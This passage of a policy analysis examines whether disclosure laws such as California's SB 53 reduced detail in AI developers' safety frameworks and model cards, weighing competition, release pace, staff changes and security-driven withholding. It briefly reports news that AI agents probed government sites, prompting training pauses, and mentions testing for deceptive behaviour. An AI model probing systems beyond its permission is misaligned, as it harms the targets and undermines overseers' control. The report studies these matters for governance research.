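The share of changes that weaken a commitment moved the other way, from 0.78 (113 of 144) before 2026 to 0.72 (117 of 162) after. These figures cover all twelve traced revisions, since comparing two texts doesn't require a changelog. On its face, the drop counts against the commitment claim.

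But the "before" group again contains revisions that the law could have influenced, including one that xAI published on 30 December 2025, two days before the effective date. Splitting the same counts into three periods gives a different shape:

| Date of new version | Existing commitments weakened | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before 8 July 2025 | 78 of 90 | 0.87 |
| 8 July to 31 December 2025 | 35 of 54 | 0.65 |
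| From 1 January 2026 | 117 of 162 | 0.72 |

The weakening share was highest before SB 53 imposed any publication duties. Under the commitment claim, we would also expect a cluster of deletions between the signing at the end of September 2025 and the end of that year. Only one framework revision in Zhu's corpus falls in those months, and in it xAI weakened one commitment, strengthened three and added five. This is evidence against the simplest form of the claim, but it isn't decisive, because a developer could have loosened its promises earlier, as DeepMind did in September, or waited, as Anthropic did until February 2026, when it weakened 56 of the 60 existing commitments that it materially changed. Anthropic also published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, which isn't among the traced revisions.

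The weakening share leaves out additions, which matter a good deal for detail. Additions rose from about a quarter of all material changes before 2026 to about 43% afterwards, largely because Meta added 57 commitments in one revision. A developer can weaken most of its old commitments and still publish a framework with more checkable facts than the last one.

### The fall in the Transparency Index

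The Foundation Model Transparency Index is better known and fell much further. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score AI companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, which range from training data and energy use to risk testing and usage policies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score of 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 41 in December 2025. The 17-point drop came while several disclosure laws were on their way, so it could be read as evidence that such laws backfire.

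SB 53 is an unlikely cause because the companies chose the models to be scored as of May 2025 and prepared their reports in May and June, before SB 53 imposed any publication duties. They could still correct and add to their reports in August and September, so the dates don't completely rule out the law. The EU's rules had been law since 2024 and are a more plausible cause. But most of the 17 points can be explained without any law.

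The 2024 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index covered 14 developers and the 2025 edition covered 13, but only nine were in both. The group behind the StarCoder model, which had the top 2024 score of 85, was one of the five that left. The four that joined, with their 2025 scores, were Alibaba (26), DeepSeek (32), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14), according to the project's web page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Without those four, the 2025 average is 49.2, which is 8.5 points above the published average.

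Scores fell for seven of the nine companies: Mistral by 37 points, Meta by 29, OpenAI by 14, AI21 Labs by 9, Google by 6, Anthropic by 5 and Amazon by 2, for a total of 102. The published averages and rankings imply that IBM and Writer gained between 40 and 65 points combined, so the average fall across all nine was between 4 and 7 points.

The researchers also changed how they gathered information. In 2024 every company filled in a report on all 100 indicators, and many published facts for the first time. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that this new information raised the average score by 14.2 points. Without it, the 2024 average would have been about 44, close to the 2025 average of 41. In 2025 only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%, and the researchers compiled reports themselves for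 six developers, including Anthropic and Mistral. They searched public sources by hand and with an AI agent. The agent found relevant material that the human searchers had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, so the score of a company that doesn't submit a report depends partly on how the researchers search.

| Companies compared | Change in average, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| All companies in each edition | −17 |
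| The nine in both editions | −4 to −7 |
| The seven that reported for themselves both times | −3 to +1 |

It is fair to object that refusing to fill in the report is itself a loss of transparency. A company that expects legal liability for its statements might well decline to volunteer more of them. But the reasons Wan and colleagues list are more mundane. One company did not consider itself an AI developer, another thought this kind of transparency unsuitable for a business that sells to enterprises, and a third was too busy.

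Even the last row of the table isn't a consistent comparison, because the indicators changed too. Only nine of the 100 stayed the same. The researchers made another 36 by altering, splitting or merging older ones, and 55 were new. They also deliberately made the scoring stricter. A company could previously earn a point for a vague description of what its model can do, but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically optimised for in the later stages of training. A company that published the same information in both years could easily have lost points. The seven companies' roughly unchanged average might therefore conceal an improvement, although the companies might also have kept their scores up by learning how the Index works.

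A before-and-after comparison can still identify a few facts that a company once published and then stopped publishing. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model, but in 2025 it did not. That is a real loss of detail, though the two years' disclosures cover different models and the missing facts don't concern catastrophic risk.

### Fuller frameworks and approaching deadlines

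The Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades nine companies, links fuller documents with the law. It reports that five developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) have published and updated "fuller frameworks" as "US/EU compliance deadlines near", though these sometimes lack quantitative thresholds and independent audits.

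The description is plausible, at least for Meta, given its 57 additions. The sentence doesn't say that the deadlines caused the updates, but most readers will take it that way, and the only evidence it gives for a link is timing. It also doesn't specify the deadlines. The Institute collected evidence until 3 June 2026, when SB 53 had been in force for five months, so the upcoming deadlines would be the start of EU enforcement in August and New York's law in January 2027.

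Zhu's list of versions allows a rough check on whether developers were revising more often. It contains eight labelled revisions in 2025 and ten between January and early July 2026. Anthropic made two of the 2025 revisions and five of the 2026 ones. The other developers made six in 2025 and five in about half of 2026, so their pace increased, but the numbers are tiny. Meta and Microsoft published their first frameworks in February 2025, the deadline set at the Seoul summit. They published their next versions 12 to 14 months later, and a routine yearly review would also produce that gap.

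Microsoft's changelog is better evidence of a link between disclosure laws and framework changes than timing alone. Microsoft had promised an explicit discussion every six months of how its framework might need to improve, and changed this to at least every twelve months. The company gave regulation as a reason, describing the change as "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". But the change weakened the commitment, so the example doesn't fit easily with the idea that disclosure laws made frameworks more detailed.

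Mistral is French and so faces the European rules at home, yet it came last in the Institute's ranking, and the Institute advised it to publish a full safety framework. If approaching deadlines were enough to make companies publish frameworks, Mistral should have had one. This counterexample is imperfect, because the European rules don't always require publication and Mistral's models may not be large enough for the strictest duties. Still, it suggests examining what happened at companies that didn't update, as well as at the five that did.

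### What timing can support

The most reliable use of timing is to rule causes out. OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, nearly three months before SB 53 gained its publication duties. That revision weakened 30 of the 32 existing commitments that it materially changed, one of the highest shares in Zhu's corpus. Whatever drove it, those duties did not. (The EU's law was already on the books, so the same argument doesn't clear the EU.)

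Timing can also be evidence that a law caused a change if the change is sharp and specific. Suppose five developers left their frameworks alone for two years, then all added the same legally required facts within a month of a deadline. Few other explanations would fit. Zhu's data don't show this pattern. In date order, the unannounced shares are 0.56, 0.57, 0.75, 0.86, 0.67, 0.67, 0.48 and 0.71. They don't jump in January 2026, and if there was a rise, it began in September 2025 and had mostly gone by April. With only eight numbers, people can find an explanation for any order, such as lawyers who were nervous at first and relaxed when no lawsuits came.

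Showing that nothing changed is just as hard. Even if the 392 changes were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about −3 to +17 points, and the true uncertainty is larger. The data are compatible with a law that had no effect on the rate and with one that changed it by ten points.

A longer series would help, particularly one with several versions from each developer before the law was expected, but no such series exists for frameworks. Anthropic has published the most versions, nine, but had revised its framework only three times by the end of 2025. System cards come out with every major model and would give many more dates, but Zhu's corpus excludes them.

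## Competition, release pace and changes of staff

Competition can make safety documents less detailed, independently of any disclosure law. A developer racing its rivals has less time to test a model and write up the results. It also has a reason to call a release "experimental" or "not frontier" to avoid having to publish a system card, and to drop promises its rivals never made. Staff changes can have similar effects if the people who ran the tests or pushed to publish the results leave.

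In a passage that Willison (2026) reposted in June, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that a developer recovers much of a model's training cost in its first few months on the market, before rivals catch up and margins shrink, so each week of delay cuts into that period. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million is small by comparison. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in that much in about 26 minutes, so the fine alone is unlikely to make a developer postpone a launch.

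### Late cards in spring 2025

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. In the launch post, *Gemini 2.5*, Kavukcuoglu (2025) called the model Google's most intelligent and the release "experimental". The newsletter Transformer pointed out that the announcement never mentioned safety, and that a new image feature in ChatGPT had drawn attention away from the launch that week.

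Google had agreed at the White House in July 2023 to publish a report on every major public release more powerful than the current state of the art, and it made similar promises to the G7 countries and at the Seoul summit, according to Nolan and Kahn's *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (2025). On 2 April a spokesperson told them that the documents were "forthcoming". Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated 16 April, 22 days after the launch.

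Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was six pages long. In *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology called it "meager" and suggested that Google might not have finished its tests, or might have adopted a policy of holding back results until the model reached all users. Unfinished tests would point to a lack of time, whereas a policy of holding back results would leave the same gap even in a month with few releases. Google denied breaking its commitments and promised a fuller report when the final version came out.

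Other developers' safety documents were also late or short that spring. OpenAI released deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, weeks before it published its system card. Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's, and Meta published no technical report on the model. SB 53 can't explain any of these cases, because the bill contained no publication duties until July 2025. The EU's duties were only months away, and they gave developers a reason to practise publishing on time.

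Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) attributes the differences in companies' scores on the Foundation Model Transparency Index mainly to each company's own priorities rather than to pressures shared by the whole industry. The best companies scored around 75, the middle group around 35 and the lowest around 15. But competition affects some companies more than others. IBM, which scored 95, isn't racing to release the most capable chatbot, while Meta and OpenAI are. Among the six companies scored every year, Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second place in 2023 to last and second-to-last in 2025.

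### Releases that need no card

On 14 April 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model was "not a frontier model" (reprinted in AllSides, 2025). OpenAI argued that its reasoning models, such as o3, did better than GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. But it also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, a model whose risks it had tested and reported.

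Google used the word "experimental" in a similar way. According to *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025), Google published technical reports only for models that it considered past the experimental stage. A model may never leave that stage. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page has no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro, and a footnote explains that Google released the model "as an experimental model only".

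A developer can also treat a stronger version as a mode of a model that already has a card. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro together on 5 March 2026, with a card for Thinking only. Parv Mahajan and a co-author (2026) first presented this as a recent lapse in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, then corrected the post because Pro models had lacked cards since at least o3-pro, and Pro is probably the same model with extra computing power and a step that picks the best of several answers. OpenAI apparently believes that a safe model stays safe when it is run many times. However, it had reported biology tests on the Pro version in the GPT-5 card because the extra computing power can improve the results.

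In 2026, Meta wrote the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* for its heavier reasoning mode, although it found no qualitatively new chemical or biological risks.

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro on 11 December 2025, before SB 53 took effect, and GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026, after it did. Both lacked their own system card, so SB 53 neither started nor stopped the practice of releasing Pro models without one.

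SB 53 makes some of these labels less useful. It defines "frontier" by computing power, so a developer can't avoid the duty to publish by pointing to a stronger model. The duty also covers substantially modified models, as the National Law Review explains. The statute excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, so a small closed test needs no report, but a "preview" open to the public probably does. If the law is working, public previews without cards should have become rarer since January 2026.

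A model labelled "preview" can still have a detailed safety document. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public because of its hacking ability, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*. Without a public launch to prepare for, Anthropic may have had more time to write the card. It also had unusually alarming results to report, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of time.

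### Time for outside testers

In 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers "just a few days" for work that had once taken weeks or months, and the reference page *Lab Behavior & Industry* repeats the claim. The claim can be partly checked against public statements about how long outside testers had access to a model before release. The blogger miclchen collected these statements in a table for *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, with help from Claude Opus 4.6, and spot-checked the result. Most of the testing in the table was done by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do on their own, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

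| Model | Release | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | about a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days to 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | a week at most |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
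| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

METR's testing time at OpenAI grew from six days in September 2024 to three weeks in August 2025, so there was no steady decline there. UK AISI's testing time at Anthropic fell from about a week to three working days. The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk, and only GPT-5, which METR received four weeks before release, comes close. The table covers only models with a published duration, and it excludes the developers' own tests, which were the main subject of the Financial Times report.

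The card for Claude Opus 4.6 shows how a lack of time can make a safety document less detailed. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, received a version of the model on 24 January 2026, twelve days before the release. According to the card, Apollo gave no formal assessment because it expected that the experiments it needed would take significant time to design. SB 53 had been in force for five weeks when the model was released, so an analyst who saw only that the card lacked an outside assessment might have blamed legal caution.

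### How fast models and cards come out

The gap between frontier releases across the major developers shrank from 38 days in 2023 to 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026, according to Segreto (2026) in *The Release Clock*, a personal blog. The gap can shrink because more developers are releasing models, even if each developer keeps the same pace. For example, if four developers each release a model every 56 days, the industry averages one release every 14 days. With seven developers on the same schedule, it averages one every 8 days.

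Each company's release pace is therefore more relevant to its documents. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) checked a remark by Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, that releases were speeding up only at Anthropic and OpenAI. It found that releases were speeding up at two developers and not at three others. If faster releases make documents less detailed, the effect should be stronger at those two.

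Crowded weeks matter too, because a developer may bring a launch forward to answer a rival. According to the chronology in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June 2026 and restored access to Claude Fable 5 the next day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 and xAI's Grok 4.5 followed on 16 July. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) is also dated 9 July. A researcher could look for less detailed cards in those 17 days, using a quieter period of the same year for comparison.

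The delay between a model's release and the publication of its card is harder to measure, because developers often give only the date of the card's latest update. Sometimes that date is enough. Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May 2026, and its card was last updated the same day, so the card can't have been late. But the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was last updated on 27 June 2025, which doesn't show the 22-day wait for its first version.

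Late publication has continued under SB 53. Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 and described its main safety findings that day in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) is dated 28 April, 20 days later. The launch post may have met the legal duty, or Meta may have posted an earlier version of the report. But readers who wanted the full evaluations may have waited about as long as Google's readers had a year before.

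### The pauses of 2026

After the July incidents, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). In September OpenAI stopped more of its work, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (September 2026).

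These pauses are poor tests of whether a shortage of time makes documents less detailed. They stopped training and evaluation, so the people who produce test results may have had less to report, while safety staff were busy investigating the incidents. The incidents also gave both companies more to explain and damaged reputations to repair. No published study has yet measured whether their cards became more detailed.

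Google, meanwhile, kept up its release pace. Google DeepMind lists seven Gemini model cards as last updated between July and September 2026, compared with six for the whole first half of the year. Some of these updates may be revisions of older cards. Even so, competitive pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic probably didn't ease while they paused.

### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Companies can also weaken their promises because rivals made none. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, originally committed the company to add stronger safeguards if a model reached a dangerous capability, and to pause if it couldn't add them in time. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this policy with version 3.0, which weakened most of the existing commitments it materially changed.

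Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its tests no longer settled whether a model had crossed a threshold. The models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could not make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high. Long laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models were available. Second, government action had been slow, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the safeguards were more than any single company could put in place. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable states is "currently not possible".

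GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* interprets Anthropic's main justification as a collective action problem, since a developer that stops alone falls behind without making the world much safer. Anthropic argued in the policy that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". PC Gamer quotes both remarks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, as does *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

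OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed it to consider releasing a model with a "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one, according to Kahn and Nolan. By summer 2026, the Future of Life Institute had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause, in some cases with conditions about competitors. OpenAI revised its framework before SB 53 imposed any publication duties, so at least part of this trend began without the California law.

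In its explanation, Anthropic cites disclosure laws as a success. It presents SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice as signs that its approach spread. If anything, it complains that there is too little regulation.

The law could still have influenced the rewrite through a step that Anthropic doesn't mention. Anthropic handles its legal duties partly through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which may have left it freer to fill its voluntary policy with goals it describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared". A developer can't breach a nonbinding goal, so a cautious lawyer would approve of the change. Anthropic says the new roadmap of safety goals gives much more detail than the law requires, which could also be true.

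One change in version 3.0 fits fairly well with the pressure to release models faster. Zhu found that Anthropic had dropped a rule requiring a comprehensive assessment when "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grew fourfold. Anthropic instead promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, which limits the routine work to between two and four reports a year, however many models it releases. The framework lost a checkable number, but the Risk Reports may contain facts that Anthropic hadn't published before. Someone who measures only the framework would record a loss of detail and miss any new facts in the reports.

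### What would tell pace from law

If developers leave out facts because they lack time, their model cards should be later and less detailed in weeks with many releases, and the missing facts should appear afterward. Statements left out because of legal caution should be ones that could lead to a lawsuit, and they should stay missing however much time the developer had.

| | Lack of time | Legal caution |
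|---|---|---|
| When cards are thinnest | Crowded weeks | Any week once the law is in prospect |
| What is missing | Results that take longest to produce, on any subject | Claims about catastrophic risk and compliance |
| Three months later | Most of it has appeared | It is still missing |
| A launch with no rival nearby | Full card | The same gaps |

The third row can be measured as the percentage of missing facts that a developer later restores. Suppose a developer normally states 24 facts from a list of 40, but a new card has only 14. If the updated card has 22 facts three months later, the developer has restored eight of the ten missing facts, a recovery of 80%, which suggests a lack of time. If the updated card has 15, the recovery is 10%, which fits legal caution better.

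A low recovery doesn't prove legal caution, though, because when new models arrive every few weeks, the people who could finish an old card are already working on the next one. The developer's next launch in a quiet period is a better check, since a developer that was only short of time should return to 24 facts. Withholding details that could help an attacker would also leave lasting gaps in the sections on catastrophic risk, so the table can't distinguish that cause from legal caution.

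The test works less well for promises, since a developer that drops a pledge to pause because its rivals have none has little reason to restore it in a quiet month. Comparing promises by how hard they are to keep is more informative. Competition should weaken promises that are hard to keep, such as pausing a launch or buying very strong security. Legal caution should also remove precise promises that are easy to keep, such as a stated number of participants in a trial. Version 3.0 had losses of both kinds.

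SB 53 may have changed when rushed developers publish, so an analyst should measure detail at a fixed number of days after each launch. Before 2026, a rushed developer could publish nothing at launch and a decent card three weeks later. Now that the report is due by launch, the developer may publish a thin card on time and add to it afterwards. Suppose detail used to be zero at launch and 0.50 in the first card three weeks later, and is now 0.35 at launch and 0.50 after three weeks. Comparing first cards shows a fall of 0.15, comparing detail on launch day shows a rise of 0.35, and comparing detail three weeks after launch shows no difference.

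Haste and legal pressure can also strengthen each other. According to Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, xAI published a safety policy in August 2025 and soon afterwards violated it by releasing a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1. A hurried developer breaks promises more often, so under SB 53 it has more to gain from making them vague. The law might, for example, reduce detail by 0.02 at a careful company and by 0.10 at a hurried one. The hurried company's loss of detail could not then be divided into a share due to haste and a share due to the law, because part of it required both.

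### Who left, who arrived and when

A change of staff is easy to date, which makes it tempting as an explanation. The table lists some prominent changes at four developers.

| Date | Change | Nearby change in documents |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike leave OpenAI | Framework rewritten 11 months later |
| October 2024 | Jared Kaplan takes over as Anthropic's responsible scaling officer | Version 2.0 of its policy, announced the same day |
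| October 2024 | Miles Brundage leaves OpenAI | Late deep research card in early 2025; framework rewritten in April |
| June 2025 | Alexandr Wang takes charge of AI at Meta | New framework and first Safety & Preparedness Report ten months later |
| August 2025 | Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder, leaves xAI | Safety policy the same month |
| December 2025 | OpenAI advertises for a head of preparedness | SB 53 takes effect days later |
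| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research, leaves Anthropic | Version 3.0 of its policy 15 days later |

Sutskever and Leike had led OpenAI's team on controlling AI systems more capable than people, and Leike wrote on X that safety had taken a back seat to products. Brundage had advised OpenAI on its readiness for very powerful AI. All three left long before the rewritten framework came out, so it would be hard to argue that any one departure caused the changes. Losing people who argue for publication could still weaken documents slowly. SB 53 can't have caused these departures, because it did not yet exist.

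Meta's new leadership is a much stronger candidate, despite the ten-month gap. Mark Zuckerberg created Meta Superintelligence Labs in June 2025 and put Wang in charge, after paying $14.3 billion for a stake in Wang's company, Scale AI (The Next Web, *Meta's Muse Spark is here*, 2026). Muse Spark was the new unit's first model (Fortune, 2026). The unit's preparedness and alignment team wrote the Muse Spark report, so the fuller report came from people who weren't in charge when Meta published the thin Llama 4 card. But the new team also had to comply with SB 53 and had a more capable model to describe.

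Sharma left two weeks before version 3.0, which is very little time to rewrite a whole policy. Staff can also resign because they know a revision is coming. Kaplan's appointment and version 2.0 were part of one announcement, so neither is a separate event that could explain the other.

Google DeepMind had the same chief executive, Demis Hassabis, before and after the missing Gemini card, so a document can go missing without a change of leader. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, so it is hard to attribute a lack of detail in the company's documents to the loss of one.

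OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness days before SB 53 took effect. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the vacancy on X and gave reasons other than the law, including the effect of models on mental health and their growing ability to find security flaws. The advertisement could easily be mistaken for a response to the law because of its timing, but the vacancy might have existed anyway.

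### When a staff change is the law's own effect

A staff change is a confounder if it would have happened without the law and a channel for the law's effect if the law caused it, but many cases are mixed. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* finds that delayed and withheld releases became less common over time, and suggests that AI companies may be maturing from research groups into commercial companies with proper compliance functions. Such a company would hire some lawyers even without SB 53. If it hires five and would have hired two without the law, the law caused only three of the hires.

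An example with twenty developers, ten covered by a disclosure law and ten not, shows what goes wrong when an analyst controls for a channel through which the law acts. In both groups, hiring lawyers lowers the detail score of a developer's card from 0.60 to 0.50, and the law affects detail only by leading developers to hire lawyers. Two developers in each group would have hired lawyers without the law, and the law leads six more of the covered developers to hire them.

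| | Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| With lawyers | 8 developers, detail 0.50 | 2 developers, detail 0.50 |
| Without lawyers | 2 developers, detail 0.60 | 8 developers, detail 0.60 |
| Average detail | 0.52 | 0.58 |

The law's effect is 0.52 − 0.58 = −0.06. This drop equals the extra share of developers that hired lawyers, 0.6, times the 0.10 by which lawyers lower the score. If the analyst compares only developers with the same staffing, the estimated effect is zero, because in both groups those with lawyers score 0.50 and those without score 0.60. The analyst would then wrongly report that the law did nothing.

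Controlling for lawyers can also create an apparent effect that doesn't exist. Suppose the two developers in each group that would have hired lawyers anyway did so after a public scandal, which also made them add detail, so their cards score 0.55. The uncovered developers with lawyers then average 0.55, while the covered ones average about 0.51 because six of the eight had no scandal. The difference of −0.04 comes entirely from comparing developers that hired lawyers for different reasons, but it could be mistaken for a direct effect of the law, separate from the lawyers.

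A disclosure law can also affect the detail of safety documents by changing when models are released. According to GovAI, developers delayed or withheld 11% of model releases in the EU relative to the United States, and regulation is one plausible reason. A developer might also hurry a launch into December 2025 to avoid a duty that begins in January. The law would then be partly responsible for the crowded release weeks, and correcting for them would remove part of the law's effect from the estimate.

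The safest controls are facts from before the law was expected. For SB 53, these include the size of a developer's legal team in June 2025 and the developer's usual gap between releases up to then. The law's publication duties cannot have caused either of them. For later changes, researchers need to know why they happened as well as when. A job advertisement that names SB 53 or the EU's AI Act is evidence that hiring was a channel through which the law affected documents. A resignation letter about pay or a new company suggests that the departure is a confounder, provided the writer is being frank.

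## Detail withheld because it could help an attacker

Publishing some details of a dangerous-capability test could help an attacker. If a system card printed the questions from a biological weapons test with the model's best answers, people who wanted such a weapon could learn from them. Developers would therefore leave out some test detail even if no disclosure law existed. This security reason grew stronger in 2025 and 2026, as models improved at biology and hacking. Disclosure laws arrived in the same years, so an analyst can easily mistake security omissions for legal caution. Security can't justify every gap, though, because some missing facts, such as a sample size, would be no use to an attacker. An analyst can therefore judge the likely cause of an omission by whether the missing fact would help an attacker, as a laboratory protocol would.

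### Why the danger grew

Publishing a model's answer is more dangerous when the answer is good. A muddled reply to a virology question harms nobody, but recent models give much better answers. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) states that OpenAI's new model scored higher on three of SecureBio's biology benchmarks than any model SecureBio had tested before.

The risk levels developers assign to their own models have also risen. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on how well models refuse dangerous biology requests, reviews these levels as of July 2026. Anthropic applied safeguards equivalent to its ASL-3 standard to Claude Opus 4.8 because the model might help people with basic technical training make known biological weapons. Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level for such weapons, but Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold, and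 the company took precautions with both.

These levels are an awkward measure of hazard because companies can redefine them. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. An analyst who uses the official thresholds to date the growth of the hazard would miss any increase that meets the old definition but not the new one.

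Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*. Detail about hacking probably stays dangerous for less time than detail about biology, because a description of a software flaw is mostly harmless once somebody fixes the software. If developers withhold detail for safety, we should expect them to publish hacking details some months later, while they might keep a pathogen protocol secret permanently.

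Stronger models also come with more safeguards, and each safeguard adds details worth withholding. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections include classifiers that block dangerous requests and rewards for people who report ways around them. Both attackers and readers of a card would like to know how often attempts to bypass the classifiers succeed and which methods work.

### The developers' case

Developers have good arguments for withholding more than outsiders would like. A company can add a fact to a safety document later but can't retract one after publication, and a mistake could at worst cause an epidemic. The company also can't be sure what its readers already know, so a step that looks trivial to a safety researcher may be the one a would-be attacker is missing.

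Facts that are harmless alone can help an attacker when combined. An overall score is of little use, but separate scores for each stage of making a weapon would show where the model is most useful. A striking headline result may attract people who hadn't thought of using a model. Even an explanation of what is missing could help attackers work out what to look for, and SB 53 allows for this by requiring an explanation only as far as the reason for secrecy permits.

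Even when test questions wouldn't help an attacker, there is reason to hide them, because questions published online can end up in the next model's training data, and the test then measures memory.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert report that Senator Wiener drew on for SB 53, lists security and trade secrets among the interests that transparency can harm. It also concludes that, for now, transparency can improve without immediately forcing a trade-off with those interests. If so, developers could publish a good deal more before the risk of helping attackers became the real obstacle.

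### The STREAM standard

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) tried to separate what a developer can safely publish from what it can't. After consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, they proposed a standard with 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capability. Among other things, a report should state how many questions the test had, who marked the answers, which version of the model took it, the margin of error, and how human experts did on the same test. A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies.

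The information has to be in the report itself, so a figure that appears only in the benchmark's original paper doesn't count. The score measures only reporting, so a badly designed test can earn full marks if the developer describes it completely.

Before settling the list, McCaslin and colleagues asked biosecurity experts, outside testers and people familiar with testing at the major developers which criteria might be sensitive, and they changed or removed those. What remains is therefore close to a list of facts that specialists think a developer can publish safely. (Since the consultation included people from the companies, a merely inconvenient criterion could have disappeared in the same way as a dangerous one.)

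A developer can keep a dangerous fact private without losing points. It has to say in the report that it gave the fact to an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, and that party has to provide a statement about it, called an attestation. For instance, an outside reviewer might confirm, without revealing the prompts, that the developer tried hard enough to bring out the model's full ability. The developer may also withhold methods for getting around safeguards if it has shared them with a third party.

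The developer may black out major parts of an example question, as long as readers can still see how complex the task is. The sample that McCaslin and colleagues wrote leaves out the pathogen and the procedures, but it still shows the question's form, the rough length of some of the missing passages, and how difficult the question is compared with the rest of the test.

The attestation rule affects how detail is measured. Suppose a card states 24 of the 40 facts on a list, and the next card replaces four hazardous ones with outside attestations. The share of facts published falls from 0.60 to 0.50, but the share published or attested stays at 0.60. If the analyst reports both figures, readers can see how much of the fall is covered by outside checks.

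### Three reports from spring 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM standard to the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These cards were among the most detailed of the time, so the results probably overstate how well the industry reports its tests. Two of the researchers graded most of the tests independently, and all three then met to settle disagreements. Only one analyst did the first grading of the Gemini card. They sent their judgments to the companies' safety teams for comment. All three had helped to write STREAM, so they knew the standard well but were not neutral.

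| Card | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| OpenAI o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 (36%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported test | 11 of 23 (48%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 (26%) |

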